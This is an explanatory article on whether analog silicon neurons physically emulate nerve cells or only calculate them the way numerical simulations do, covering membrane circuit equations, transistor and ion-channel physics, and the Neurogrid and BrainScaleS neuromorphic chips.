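# Analog silicon neurons and numerical brain simulations: is building a neuron in circuitry different from calculating one?

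## Two ways to reproduce a neuron: building a circuit and calculating numbers

A silicon neuron is an electronic circuit designed to behave like a nerve cell. Engineers have built such circuits since the late 1980s, partly to learn how nervous systems work and partly to make computers that need less power. In many of these circuits, a voltage rises and falls much as the voltage across a living neuron's membrane does. Most scientists who model neurons instead write equations for the membrane's voltage and have a digital computer calculate it one moment after another.

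Numerical simulation means calculating a system's states as coded numbers, step by step, on a digital computer. Physical emulation means building a circuit whose own voltages and currents follow the equations of the modelled system. Published papers use "simulation" and "emulation" more loosely, and some describe machines that only calculate neurons as "emulating" them.

### The membrane as an electrical circuit

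A neuron, like any cell, has a thin fatty membrane with salty fluid on both sides. The two fluids contain different amounts of sodium, potassium and other charged atoms, or ions, which creates a voltage across the membrane called the membrane potential. In a typical resting neuron, the inside is roughly 70 millivolts (mV) below the outside. Ions cannot cross the fatty layer itself, but they can pass through protein pores called ion channels, many of which open or close depending on the voltage.

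That dependence on voltage makes a neuron fire. If the membrane potential rises far enough, sodium channels open and let positive charge in, which raises the voltage further and opens more sodium channels. Within about a millisecond those channels shut, potassium channels let positive charge out, and the voltage drops back. This brief surge is called a spike, or action potential. It travels down the cell's output fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell. Each arriving spike slightly raises or lowers the receiver's voltage. If enough spikes that raise it arrive close together, the receiver fires too.

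They have to come close together because the membrane leaks. In the textbook Neuronal Dynamics, in its section *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, the leak follows from elementary electricity. The membrane insulates well, so charge that enters the cell piles up on it, as charge piles up on a capacitor. It does not insulate perfectly, so the charge slowly seeps away, as it would through a resistor. Current has to go somewhere, and with no input from outside, the current that changes the charge on the membrane must equal the current through the leak:

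C dV/dt = g(E − V)

Here V is the membrane potential, t is time, and dV/dt is the rate at which V changes. C is the capacitance, the amount of charge needed to shift V by one volt. E is the resting potential, where the leak current stops. The leak conductance g, which is one divided by the resistance R, gives the current that flows for each volt of distance from rest. When V lies above E the right-hand side is negative and V falls, quickly at first and then more slowly as it nears rest. The solution is an exponential decay:

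V(t) − E = (V(0) − E) × e^(−t/τ), where τ = C/g

The time constant τ is the time in which the voltage's distance from rest shrinks to about 37% of its starting value. Neuronal Dynamics gives it as around 10 milliseconds (ms) for a typical neuron, about ten times the length of a spike. An input current adds to the right-hand side of the equation. A short pulse that delivers a charge q raises the voltage by q/C, and its exact shape doesn't matter as long as it is much shorter than τ. If a second pulse arrives 1 ms after the first, it adds to about 90% of the first one's effect. After 30 ms, only about 5% remains.

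The leaky equation cannot produce a spike by itself. The simplest remedy is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which adds a threshold. When V reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets V to a lower value. It leaves out the spike's shape, which the textbook justifies by saying that one neuron's spikes all look much alike, so only their presence and timing can carry information. This drastically simplifies a cell, and the simplification is the same in a program and a circuit designed around the same equation.

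### Calculating the decay

Take a membrane with a time constant of 10 ms that starts 10 mV above rest and receives no input. A digital computer cannot follow it through every instant, so the programmer divides time into steps. The plainest method, forward Euler, takes the slope at the start of a step and assumes that it holds until the end. For the leaky equation this reduces to one multiplication:

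new distance from rest = old distance × (1 − h/τ)

where h is the length of the step. With steps of 0.1 ms the multiplier is 0.99. The distance goes from 10 mV to 9.9, then to 9.801, and after a hundred steps, which make up 10 ms of the membrane's time, it has reached 3.66 mV. The exact answer is 10/e, or 3.68 mV. The computed value comes out low because the true slope flattens during each step while the calculation holds on to the steeper slope from the step's beginning.

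Shorter steps reduce the error. Steps of 1 ms give 3.49 mV and steps of 0.01 ms give 3.677 mV, with each tenfold increase in the number of steps cutting the error to about a tenth. Other methods can achieve greater accuracy with less computation. *Neuromorphic architectures as numerical solvers for computational neuroscience* (Jordan, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Ralston's method, which evaluates the slope twice in each step. In this example, with the same 0.1 ms steps, it comes within 0.0001 mV of the exact value.

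Making the steps smaller stops helping at some point, because a computer stores each number in a limited number of bits and has to round. Jordan and colleagues point out that rounding errors accumulate as the number of steps grows, so each method has a best step size, where rounding error balances the error from the step size itself. For example, suppose a chip stores the membrane's distance from its resting voltage as a whole number of hundredths of a millivolt, and each step reduces that distance by one percent. A distance of 10 mV is stored as 1000 and becomes 990 after one step. Below 0.5 mV, a one-percent decrease is less than half a unit, so rounding to the nearest unit restores the old number and the calculated voltage never returns to rest. Finer units would leave it closer to rest.

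The computer stores the modelled voltage as a pattern of bits. Each bit is a physical state, typically a voltage near one of two levels. When the modelled voltage fell by one percent, four of the ten bits flipped and the other six stayed the same, so none of the physical voltages fell by one percent.

Time is also a number in the calculation. A fast processor can run the hundred steps in far less than 10 ms, and a person with a pencil could take an afternoon and get the same answer. Large models have often run slower than real time. *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* (Serruya, 2017) cites a 2008 run in which an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer took more than an hour to simulate one second of activity in 22 million neurons.

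### Letting a capacitor discharge

The same decay occurs in a circuit made of a 1-microfarad capacitor and a 10-kilohm resistor. The product of resistance and capacitance, RC, is 10 ms. When the capacitor is charged to 10 mV and the resistor is connected across it, a current of 1 microampere begins to flow. As charge leaves the capacitor, the voltage falls and drives less current, so the remaining charge leaves more slowly. After 10 ms, 3.68 mV remain. The circuit does this without using a step size, storing numbers or calculating slopes. It follows the leaky equation because that equation describes capacitors and resistors. Membrane modellers borrowed the equation from circuits.

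In the analog circuit, one capacitor's voltage represents the variable V, so a voltmeter across the capacitor reads V directly. A numerical simulation stores V as bits in memory cells. A voltmeter on one cell reads only one bit, and recovering V requires all the bits and knowing how they encode it.

The circuit can be less accurate than the calculation. If the resistor is up to 5% off its nominal value, as a cheap one may be, the voltage after 10 ms can lie anywhere from 3.49 to 3.86 mV. The computer's 3.66 was much closer to the mathematical answer than either extreme. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to tell physical emulation from numerical simulation, because an imprecise capacitor still physically discharges, while a computer calculates the discharge, even if it does so to fifty decimal places.

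*Six Networks on a Universal Neuromorphic Computing Substrate* describes *Spikey*, a chip built on this principle with 384 neurons. Each neuron's membrane potential is represented by the voltage across a capacitor, which changes continuously in time. Every neuron needs its own capacitor, as Schemmel states in *Spike-based Analog Computing with BrainScaleS* for later chips from the same Heidelberg group. A digital processor can instead handle its neurons one at a time, fetching each neuron's numbers, updating them and storing them again.

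This affects how the two methods scale. On a given computer, a larger model generally takes longer to calculate. In the circuit, all the capacitors charge and discharge at once, so a network of 500 neurons runs in the same time as a network of five, provided the chip has room for it. Baumbach, Billaudelle and colleagues, who work with BrainScaleS, attribute this to their hardware replicating the physics of neurons rather than solving the equations numerically. That wording is rather strong, since the circuit uses electrons in transistors and the cell uses ions in salt water. At least so far, the two share only an equation and a voltage that follows it.

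A circuit also handles time differently from a computer. The engineer Giacomo Indiveri, of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, writes in the lecture slides *Real-time mixed-signal electronic circuits for understanding and implementing neural computation* (2025) that the approach "lets time represent itself". In the shop-bought circuit, the first 10 ms of the decay take 10 ms. The designer can choose parts that make the decay faster or slower, but nobody can pause the capacitor halfway and resume later, as a computer routinely does with a calculation when it switches tasks.

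### Analog, digital and "neuromorphic"

A circuit is analog when its voltages or currents can vary continuously and their exact size matters. It is digital when only a few separate levels count, nearly always two. Most large systems of silicon neurons use mixed-signal chips, which combine the two, because noise corrupts an analog voltage on its way across a chip, while an all-or-nothing pulse gets through. Designers typically keep the membrane potential analog and local, and when a neuron fires, digital circuits send out a short message with that neuron's address. Schemmel notes that this resembles biology, where the membrane voltage is graded and the spike either happens or does not.

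Mixed-signal chips can combine the two methods. On BrainScaleS-2, the analog part emulates the neurons, while small digital processors beside it calculate how synapse strengths should change. Schemmel's slides label the first a "physical model" and the second a "numerical model". Asking how a machine reproduces a particular variable is therefore safer than sorting whole machines into emulators and simulators.

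The word "neuromorphic" is used for both approaches. According to Indiveri (2021), in *Introducing "Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering"*, Carver Mead coined it at Caltech in the late 1980s for chips whose electronic circuits mimic the architecture of nervous systems. Mead had analog circuits in mind. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead credited the effectiveness of biological systems mainly to their use of elementary physical phenomena as the basic operations of computing and of the relative sizes of signals to represent information. The term then spread to digital chips, conventional processors that run models of spiking neurons, new kinds of memory device and algorithms.

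Some of the best-known neuromorphic machines contain no silicon neurons in Mead's sense. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, can link up to a million small programmable processor cores and calculates its neurons in software. Intel's Loihi can hold about 130,000 neurons on 128 cores, using purely digital circuits made for the purpose. Jordan and colleagues write that current digital hardware for spiking neurons corresponds to a forward Euler solver with fixed-point arithmetic, in which numbers are stored as whole multiples of a small fixed unit. Such dedicated hardware repeats the procedure in the worked example, multiplying by 0.99 and rounding, for thousands of neurons.

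Over the past decade or so, much of the field has moved toward digital designs, which gain more from each improvement in chip manufacturing and suffer less from noise and small differences between transistors. In 2021 Indiveri counted only a small number of academic groups still following the original analog programme, and described it as high-risk basic research. *Event-Based Vision at the Edge*, a review from April 2026, reports the same shift, from mixed-signal systems rooted in neuroscience to configurable digital platforms for machine learning.

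In October 2025 Indiveri (2025) announced a commentary in the journal *Neuron*, "Neuromorphic is dead. Long live neuromorphic", which traces the field's turn towards digital and AI-centred work and calls for a revival. NeuroBriefs (2026) summarises the commentary as a plea to return to analog systems that physically mimic neurons and to build closer ties with neuroscience. Indiveri calls himself an "old school neuromorph", so he is not a neutral observer, but he is not alone in complaining about the word. In *Neuromorphic to me*, the computational neuroscientist Alexander James White (2025) finds the label's breadth useful for bringing different people together, but also complains that it has become "a fuzzy marketing term". Jordan and colleagues, by contrast, are content to treat the neuromorphic chip as an equation solver, and they propose one that does not use spikes.

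Engineers mostly argue about power, precision and what one can learn by building. The comparison also bears on an older argument by the philosopher John Searle, who held that a computer simulation of a brain no more produces a mind than a simulation of a storm makes anyone wet. The capacitor's voltage physically fell from 10 mV to 3.68 mV, while the computer calculated that fall without any voltage in it making the same change. This raises the question of whether Searle's objection also applies to a neuron built from real voltages.

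## How current in a transistor resembles current through an ion channel

Mead saw a closer relationship between transistors and ion channels than between a discharging capacitor and a leaky membrane, which may share only an equation. In both transistors and ion channels, he argued, heat carries charged particles over an energy barrier, and a voltage raises or lowers that barrier, so the current changes exponentially with the voltage. If he was right, the exponential relationship comes from the same physics in a transistor as in a membrane, and the designer of a silicon neuron can use it directly instead of building it from simpler operations.

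### The transistor as an energy barrier

The usual transistor on a chip controls the current through a short strip of silicon. Charges enter the strip from a region called the source and leave through another called the drain. The gate lies above the strip, insulated from the silicon by a thin layer of oxide. Hardly any current passes through the oxide, but the gate's voltage acts on the charges underneath and so determines how many enter the strip. Engineers call this strip the channel, though it is unrelated to the protein channels of a nerve cell.

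In an n-type transistor, the moving charges are electrons. Manufacturers add impurities that give the source and drain many mobile electrons, and a different impurity that leaves very few in the silicon between them. Where the two kinds of silicon meet, an electric field forms that pushes electrons back towards the source and drain. An electron needs extra energy to cross into the middle region against this field. A p-type transistor works the same way with the signs reversed. Its moving charges are holes, places where an electron is missing, which behave like positive charges.

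Heat supplies the extra energy. Electrons constantly exchange energy with the vibrating atoms around them, and at any moment a few have far more than the average. According to the Boltzmann distribution, the share of particles with enough energy to cross a barrier falls by a factor of e, about 2.72, each time the barrier rises by kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing kT by the charge of one electron, q, gives a voltage, UT = kT/q, which is about 25 mV at room temperature. If the barrier is 250 mV high, about one electron in 22,000 can cross it.

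A positive voltage on the gate lowers the barrier. Digital circuits turn a transistor on by lowering the barrier so far that electrons crowd into the strip. Below the threshold voltage needed for this, the transistor counts as off, but a small current still leaks through because some electrons always have enough energy to enter the strip from the source. Their random motion then carries them towards the drain, where there are fewer electrons. Subthreshold circuits use this leak as their signal, although it is a nuisance in digital circuits.

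Hynna and Boahen (2007), in *Thermodynamically Equivalent Silicon Models of Voltage-Dependent Ion Channels*, give the current as the difference between two exponentials, one for the density of electrons at each end of the strip. Once the drain is about 100 mV above the source, the density at the drain end is less than 2% of the density at the source end. Designers then ignore it and say that the transistor is saturated, which leaves

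I = I0 × e^((κVg − Vs)/UT)

Vg and Vs are the gate and source voltages, measured relative to the silicon body of the chip, and I0 is a constant that depends on how the transistor was made. κ (kappa), about 0.7, is the fraction of a change in gate voltage that reaches the surface of the strip, and the rest drops across the oxide.

With these figures, the current grows by a factor of e for every 36 mV on the gate, so an increase of a third of a volt multiplies it by nearly ten thousand. This exponential growth continues until the strip holds so many electrons that they limit one another's flow. Beyond that point, Mead notes, the current grows only with the square of the voltage.

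### The Boltzmann formula for ion channels

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied a squid nerve fibre thick enough to hold a wire electrode. The electrode let them hold the membrane at a chosen voltage and measure the current that crossed it. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, reported that the membrane's sodium conductance could grow by a factor of e when the voltage changed by only 4 mV. The same growth in potassium conductance took a change of between 5 and 6 mV.

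Nobody had yet seen an ion channel, and the two physiologists wrote that even the thickness of the membrane was unknown. They could still reason backwards from the steepness. Suppose that a charged particle inside the membrane has two possible positions, and that sodium can pass only when the particle is in one of them. If the particle carries z elementary charges, a change in the membrane potential V shifts the energy difference between the positions by zq times that change. The Boltzmann distribution then gives the ratio of open sites to closed ones as e^(z(V − V½)/UT), where V½ is the voltage at which half are open. Open and closed fractions add up to one, so

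fraction open = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(V − V½)/UT))

The graph of this fraction is an S-shaped curve. It flattens far above V½, where nearly every site is open. Far below V½, the fraction is very nearly e^(z(V − V½)/UT), which is the transistor's law with z in place of κ.

The exponential has the same origin in both formulas. The energy that a voltage gives to a charge is proportional to the voltage, and the share of particles that heat lifts into a higher-energy position falls exponentially with the energy required. Heat lifts electrons into the strip in the transistor, and charged parts of the channel into the open position in the membrane.

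Mead plotted currents through nerve membranes beside the current through a transistor and called the transistor's curve "hauntingly similar". The exponential shape alone is weak evidence of a common cause, since a discharging capacitor also follows an exponential but has no barrier to cross. The case for that cause depends on the energies involved, so the steepness of the curves matters more than their shape.

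### Where the likeness fails

To get a factor of e from 4 mV when UT is 25 mV, z has to be about 6. Hodgkin and Huxley concluded that the particle behaves as though it carried six charges, or that six singly charged particles have to be in place together. In a transistor, an electron carries one charge, and only about 70% of the gate voltage acts on it. Better manufacturing can bring κ closer to 1, but a transistor of this kind will always need at least 25 mV for a factor of e.

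Later measurements widened the gap. In *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2022) explain that Hodgkin and Huxley's estimates of 6 charges for sodium and 4.5 for potassium were minimum values, correct only if all the charge moves in a single step. Methods that allow for several steps have given 12 to 16. The charges are now known to sit on the protein itself. In *Voltage-sensing domains*, Heiss and Flucher (2025) describe four voltage sensors around each pore, each with a positively charged helix that slides outward when the inside of the cell becomes less negative. Two or three charges per sensor cross the electric field, which makes 8 to 12 for the whole channel. If all four sensors must move before the pore opens, their charges add up in the exponent, but some channels can open after fewer have moved.

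The steepness also shows a difference in what crosses the barrier. In a transistor, the current consists of the electrons that cross it. Sodium ions carry one charge each, so if the membrane's voltage only helped them over a barrier, the current could not grow faster than a factor of e per 25 mV. It does grow faster, so the voltage must act mainly on something else. It moves charged parts of the protein, which opens a pore that the ions flow through. Hodgkin and Huxley predicted the tiny "gating current" that these moving charges produce, and physiologists recorded it more than twenty years later. Mead treats these two stages as one in his short account, in which ions cross a barrier that a voltage modulates.

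The carriers also differ, which matters for some philosophical tests that require a duplicate neuron to transport ions. Sodium flows into a cell largely because there is more of it outside, and potassium flows out because there is more of it inside. A silicon neuron can use electrons for both currents. The designer makes one current raise the membrane voltage and the other lower it by connecting them to different supply voltages.

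Single channels open and close abruptly and at random. Mead acknowledged that one channel can behave in much more complex ways than one electron, but replied that nerve membranes use channels in large populations, much as transistors use electrons. This is a good reply when the populations are large. If each channel is open half the time, the number open typically differs from its average by 0.1% among a million channels and by 10% among a hundred. A transistor carrying one nanoampere passes about six million electrons every millisecond, and this number varies randomly by only about 0.04%. A small patch of membrane is therefore much noisier than the transistor that represents it, unless the designer adds noise to the circuit.

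Channels also take time to open. Hodgkin and Huxley found that after a sudden change in voltage, the potassium conductance rises slowly at first and then faster, but it starts to fall immediately when the voltage returns. They modeled this by assuming that four particles must all be in place at a site for potassium to pass. If n is the fraction of particles in place, the conductance is proportional to n⁴. If n starts at zero and approaches one with a time constant τ, then after half of τ, 39% of the particles are in place, but only 2.4% of the sites have all four. The conductance falls without this delay because a site closes as soon as one particle moves away. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this picture was unlikely to be correct in detail, though the number four later turned out to match the four subunits of a typical potassium channel. A transistor's current follows its gate almost instantly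 by comparison, so a silicon neuron needs additional circuitry to reproduce the delay.

### The silicon neuron of 1991

Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built a working nerve cell from such transistors in *A silicon neuron* (1991), and attributed the circuit's efficiency to the similar physics of conduction in silicon and in membranes. Their patent, *Silicon neuron*, describes the design more fully. Each type of ion channel has its own small circuit, and these circuits connect to a capacitor that represents the membrane.

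The core of each circuit is a differential pair, two transistors that share a source and receive a fixed total current from a third. The membrane voltage V controls the gate of one, and a preset voltage Vp controls the gate of the other. Each transistor's current is exponential in its own gate voltage, so the first one's share of the total is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(V − Vp)/UT))

This is the Boltzmann formula for open channels, again with κ instead of z. The steep part of the curve has the same thermal origin as in the membrane, but the flat top has a different cause. The membrane's conductance levels off because hardly any closed channels remain, while the circuit's levels off because the third transistor supplies no more current. The share then sets the gate voltage of another transistor, which lets current flow between the capacitor and a supply voltage representing sodium or potassium.

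The silicon neuron's voltage ranged from 1.5 V, representing potassium's equilibrium potential, to 3.0 V, representing sodium's. In a living cell these potentials are about −100 mV and +50 mV, a range one-tenth as wide. The inventors chose the larger scale because, by their figures, it takes about 40 mV to change the current by a factor of e in the transistor but only about 4 mV in the channel. With every voltage stretched tenfold, a given fraction of the neuron's voltage range opens the same fraction of channels as in a living cell.

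The basic silicon neuron had a leak and the sodium and potassium currents that make a spike. The version that imitated a cell from the cerebral cortex also had a calcium current and two more potassium currents. One of those potassium currents depends on calcium and makes the neuron adapt, or fire more slowly as a constant input continues. In the circuit, every spike adds a little charge to a leaky capacitor whose voltage represents the calcium concentration. As the voltage rises, it turns on the potassium current, which opposes the input.

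Douglas and Mahowald compared this neuron with one from a cat's visual cortex, kept alive outside the animal, by injecting currents of different strengths into each. Weak currents produced no spikes, and stronger ones produced spikes at rates that rose with the current. Both neurons adapted. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* reproduces the comparison from the 1991 paper, showing the two voltage traces together, with a scale bar of 1 V for the silicon neuron and 100 mV for the living one.

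The patent says that the silicon neuron emulated the cell "very closely", but gives no numerical measure of the fit. The experimenters could adjust the strength and timing of the circuit's currents, so the result shows that a circuit with these currents can be tuned to fire like a cortical cell. It is much weaker evidence that the two share the same physics, because a computer program with suitable equations could match the same traces.

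In some places the circuit works differently from the membrane. One example is inactivation, the shutting of sodium channels that helps to end a spike. Hodgkin and Huxley multiplied the fraction of activated channels by the fraction not yet inactivated. Douglas and Mahowald instead subtracted one current from another, because that gave them an extra setting to adjust. They reproduced the channels' delays with filters, each made of a capacitor and an amplifier that acts as a resistor. Unlike a real channel's time constant, the filter's doesn't change with voltage.

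### Making the delay depend on voltage

In Hodgkin and Huxley's data, the time constant for sodium inactivation falls from about 8 ms just below the firing threshold to 1 ms at the peak of the spike. Hynna and Boahen point out that using a fixed time constant changes the spike's shape. The spike is smaller if the longest time constant is too short, because sodium channels inactivate too early, and wider if the shortest one is too long. They aimed to reproduce the variation using the physics of the transistor.

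Let u be the fraction of gating particles in the open position. Closed particles open at a rate α and open ones close at a rate β, so

du/dt = α(1 − u) − βu

At a fixed voltage, u settles at α/(α + β), with a time constant of 1/(α + β). To switch, a particle must pass through a higher-energy intermediate state, and a change in membrane potential raises the energy barrier in one direction while lowering it in the other. One rate therefore grows exponentially with voltage while the other shrinks. Their sum is smallest at intermediate voltages, so the time constant peaks there and follows a bell-shaped curve when plotted against voltage.

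The circuit uses one transistor's current for opening and another's for closing, and a capacitor accumulates the difference. The obvious way to build this fails because a transistor's current supplies only the opening rate, while the flow of opening particles is that rate multiplied by the number still closed. Connecting the capacitor to the terminal that sets the barrier makes the mismatch with the membrane worse, because the barrier then shifts as the capacitor charges. In a membrane, the particles that have already switched do not directly change the barrier for the others.

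Hynna and Boahen solved both problems by letting the capacitor's voltage represent the logarithm of u. Dividing the equation by u gives

d(log u)/dt = α(1/u − 1) − β

Closing now requires only a current proportional to β, with no multiplication. The opening term contains 1/u, which the transistor produces by itself, because its current is exponential in the capacitor's voltage and an exponential undoes a logarithm. The circuit follows the channel equation exactly as long as the transistors stay in the range where their simple law holds. *Neuronal Ion-Channel Dynamics in Silicon* (Hynna and Boahen, 2006) had already described a minimal version with two transistors and an inverter, which turns a rising voltage into a falling one.

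The 2007 version has eight transistors. One caps the opening rate, because a purely exponential rate would make the time constant shrink towards zero at high voltages, which does not happen in real channels. The researchers tested the circuit much as physiologists test a membrane, by stepping the voltage to different levels and recording the current. They obtained the S-shaped curve and the bell. One parameter of the bell was 72 mV, while the theory predicted about 125 mV. They attributed the difference to sparse data on that side of the curve, the absence of a second capping transistor, and κ changing somewhat with voltage.

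The chip's S-curve was still shallow. Its measured slope of 28.8 mV corresponds to slightly less than one gating charge and is fixed at manufacture because it depends on κ. The output current was proportional to u raised to the power 0.7, while Hodgkin and Huxley's equations use a third or fourth power. Hynna and Boahen write that squares and cubes are possible but require many more transistors.

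They call the transistor a "thermodynamic isomorph" of the gating particle. This is more accurate than comparing the transistor's electrons with sodium ions, because the voltage-controlled barrier in a membrane governs the opening and closing of the channel. The correspondence is still partial. A membrane has a fixed set of proteins that switch back and forth between two states, whereas the electrons in the circuit flow on to or off the capacitor. The capacitor's voltage also varies with the logarithm of the open fraction, a relationship that has no counterpart in the membrane. Doubling the open fraction raises the voltage by about 18 mV, whether from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

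### How much the two have in common

Current in both the transistor and the ion channel depends on the device's temperature, because the exponent contains kT/q. If either warms by 10 °C from room temperature and nothing else changes, it takes about 3% more voltage to change the current by a factor of e. A digital computer can also calculate the Boltzmann formula, but T is a stored number in the program, so warming the processor doesn't change the answer.

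Transistors and ion channels do not share other effects of temperature. Hodgkin and Huxley assumed that their channels' rates changed threefold for every 10 °C. That figure depends on the channel protein, so silicon need not match it.

The transistor and the channel follow laws of the same form, and the exponential part of the law has the same thermal cause in both. Whether they share a process depends on how one describes it. In both, heat moves charges against an energy difference that a voltage controls, but only the membrane has a protein that changes shape and lets sodium through. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that the same equations can describe different causal processes. Its example is Kepler's equations, which can be applied to a planet held by gravity and to an electron held by electric attraction. The transistor and the channel are more alike than the planet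 and the electron, since both involve electric fields and thermal motion.

The resemblance is between single components, but a neuron's behaviour also depends on how its components are connected. The transistors in the 1991 silicon neuron had the right kind of exponential relation between voltage and current, but the circuit produced its delays with filters and its inactivation with a subtraction. Its voltage could rise and fall like a cortical cell's even though some of the intermediate steps had no equivalent in the cell.

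## How whole neurons and networks are built: Neurogrid and BrainScaleS

A neuron in the cerebral cortex receives input from thousands of others. A chip has only a few flat layers of wiring, so engineers cannot give every connection in a large network its own wire. Two research groups worked around this limit in different ways. Kwabena Boahen's group at Stanford built Neurogrid, which runs a million silicon neurons at the speed of living ones by letting neighbouring neurons share synapses. Johannes Schemmel's group at Heidelberg built BrainScaleS, which gives every synapse its own circuit, so it fits far fewer neurons on each chip. Both are mixed-signal machines, with analog membranes and digital spikes.

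### The equations of a BrainScaleS-2 neuron

The current Heidelberg chip, BrainScaleS-2, implements the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, or AdEx, which consists of two coupled equations:

C dV/dt = g(E − V) + gΔ e^((V − VT)/Δ) − w + I

τw dw/dt = a(V − E) − w

As in the leaky integrate-and-fire model, V resets to a lower value, Vr, after each spike. Each spike also adds a fixed amount b to w.

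The leak g(E − V) and the input current I are familiar from the leaky membrane. The exponential term represents the positive feedback of the sodium channels as a single current. At the voltage VT, a small rise in V increases this current and the leak by the same amount. Above VT, the feedback current grows faster than the leak, and once it is strong enough, the voltage shoots up by itself. Δ sets how sharply this happens. If Δ is 2 mV, raising V by 10 mV multiplies the feedback current by almost 150.

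The variable w is a current that opposes firing and so makes the neuron adapt. After each jump, w decays with the time constant τw. The constant a also makes w follow the membrane potential between spikes.

*An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon* (Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit with roughly one block for each term in the AdEx equations.

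| Part of the model | Circuit on the chip |
|---|---|
| Capacitance C | A capacitor of up to about 2.5 picofarads |
| Leak g(E − V) | An amplifier whose output current is proportional to the difference between two voltages |
| Exponential feedback | One subthreshold transistor, with a gate voltage derived from V |
| Adaptation w and its decay | A second capacitor with its own leak, and an output stage that turns its voltage into a current on the membrane |
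| Coupling a | An amplifier that drives the second capacitor according to V − E |
| Jump b | A short current pulse to the second capacitor after each spike |
| Input I | A filter on the synaptic input line, followed by an amplifier |
| Threshold and reset | A circuit that detects the crossing and holds the membrane at Vr for a set time |

The leak was harder to build than the equation suggests. BrainScaleS-2 runs about a thousand times faster than biology, so a 10 ms membrane time constant becomes 10 microseconds (µs). With a 2.5-picofarad capacitor, this requires a resistance of about 4 megohms, and an ordinary resistor of that size would take up far too much of the chip. The designers instead used an amplifier built around a differential pair, like the one in the 1991 silicon neuron. That neuron used the pair's S-shaped response to represent the opening of channels, but the leak needs a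 straight-line response. Billaudelle and colleagues therefore apply the input voltage to the silicon body of the two transistors instead of their gates. The body affects the current less, so the response stays nearly straight over a wider range.

Only the feedback term needs the transistor's natural exponential. The measured current for that term followed the intended curve over three orders of magnitude before levelling off. The researchers report that this hardly affects spike timing, because the voltage is already rising so fast. The similarity Mead saw between transistors and ion channels matters less here than in the 1991 neuron. The designers wanted this circuit to follow the AdEx equations, and for most terms they had to flatten the exponential that Mead had wanted to exploit.

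### One spike through the chip

In *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*, Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020) explain that a spike reaches a row of synapses as a six-bit number, the address of the neuron that fired. Up to 64 neurons can send spikes along the same row, so each synapse compares the incoming address with one in its own memory and responds only if they match.

A synapse with a matching address produces a pulse of current that typically lasts 4 nanoseconds (ns). A second stored number, the synapse's weight, sets the height of the pulse. The pulse removes charge from a long wire that runs down the column of 256 synapses. This wire also serves as a capacitor, and a transistor acting as a resistor slowly restores its charge. The wire's voltage therefore drops abruptly and then recovers exponentially, taking about a thousand times as long as the pulse.

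An amplifier turns the dip into a current to or from the membrane capacitor. Each row connects to either an excitatory or an inhibitory input, so all the synapses in a row push their neurons' voltages in the same direction. The membrane's time constant is typically another ten times longer than that of the synaptic wire, which lets the effects of many spikes add up. If they add up to enough, the exponential feedback drives the voltage past the threshold.

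From there the spike is digital. A block of logic shared by 64 neuron circuits aligns it with a 125-megahertz clock, looks up the neuron's address and puts that address on an output line. A router then passes the address to other rows of synapses or off the chip.

### How well the neurons follow the model

Billaudelle and colleagues tested 128 neurons after calibration, which adjusts each circuit to compensate for manufacturing differences. They first switched the neurons to leaky integrate-and-fire behaviour and set the resting voltage above the threshold, so that each neuron fired steadily. The intervals between spikes closely matched the equations' predictions across a hundredfold range of membrane time constants.

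They then tested the full AdEx model, using firing patterns that the neuroscientist Richard Naud and colleagues had catalogued in 2008. Every neuron received a current that switched on suddenly and stayed constant. With different settings, the same circuit fired at a slowing rate, started late and sped up, opened with a burst, burst regularly with or without a delay, or fired briefly and fell silent. The researchers used the published parameters with only a few exceptions. All 128 neurons produced the intended patterns, with slight deviations in the number and timing of spikes.

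They give no figure for those deviations. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *The BrainScaleS-2 accelerated neuromorphic system with hybrid plasticity*, are slightly more cautious about similar tests, writing that "most, if not all" of the circuits could reproduce the patterns. Both sets of tests compared the chip with the AdEx model, not with recordings from cells, so they are good evidence that the circuit follows the model's equations but don't show how well those equations describe a neuron.

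Switches can also join several neuron circuits into one larger cell. Pehle and colleagues linked four circuits in a chain to represent a dendrite, one of the branching fibres through which a neuron receives input. When they stimulated one end, the resulting bump in voltage became smaller and broader as it moved along the chain, as it does in a passive dendrite.

### From one chip to many

A BrainScaleS-2 chip measures 4 by 8 millimetres and holds 512 neurons with 256 synapses each, or 131,072 in total. Because each analog neuron needs its own circuit, a larger network needs more chips.

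*The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, December 2025) describes a rack-mounted case that holds up to 24 BrainScaleS-2 chips, with about 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses in total. Each chip connects to an FPGA, a reconfigurable digital chip, and a central unit relays spikes between the 12 FPGAs on a board. The prototype they measured linked four chips. A spike took between 0.9 and 1.3 µs to travel between chips, which corresponds to about a millisecond in a brain, roughly a tenth of a typical membrane time constant. The 24 FPGAs need about 400 watts, and their overhead is more than ten times the power used by the neuromorphic chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel expect that at least 120 chips could work together in one rack, giving about 61,000 neurons.

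Its predecessor, BrainScaleS-1, was larger, with 384 chips left together on a 20-centimetre silicon wafer instead of being cut apart. According to *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026), a wafer holds nearly 200,000 AdEx neurons and about 44 million synapses, and runs 10,000 times faster than biology. Each neuron circuit has only 224 inputs. Users can merge up to 64 circuits into one neuron with up to 14,336 inputs, but a neuron of that size leaves 63 fewer circuits for other neurons.

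Connections turned out to be the limiting factor. The wafer has a limited number of switches between its communication lines and its synapses, so the software that fits a network onto it sometimes has to leave connections out. Vogginger and Mayr tried random networks in which each neuron had a 1% chance of connecting to any other. At 10,000 neurons, the software dropped more than 10% of the synapses. With a 5% chance of connection, it dropped more than a quarter. They used the first version of the software and expect the newer one to do better.

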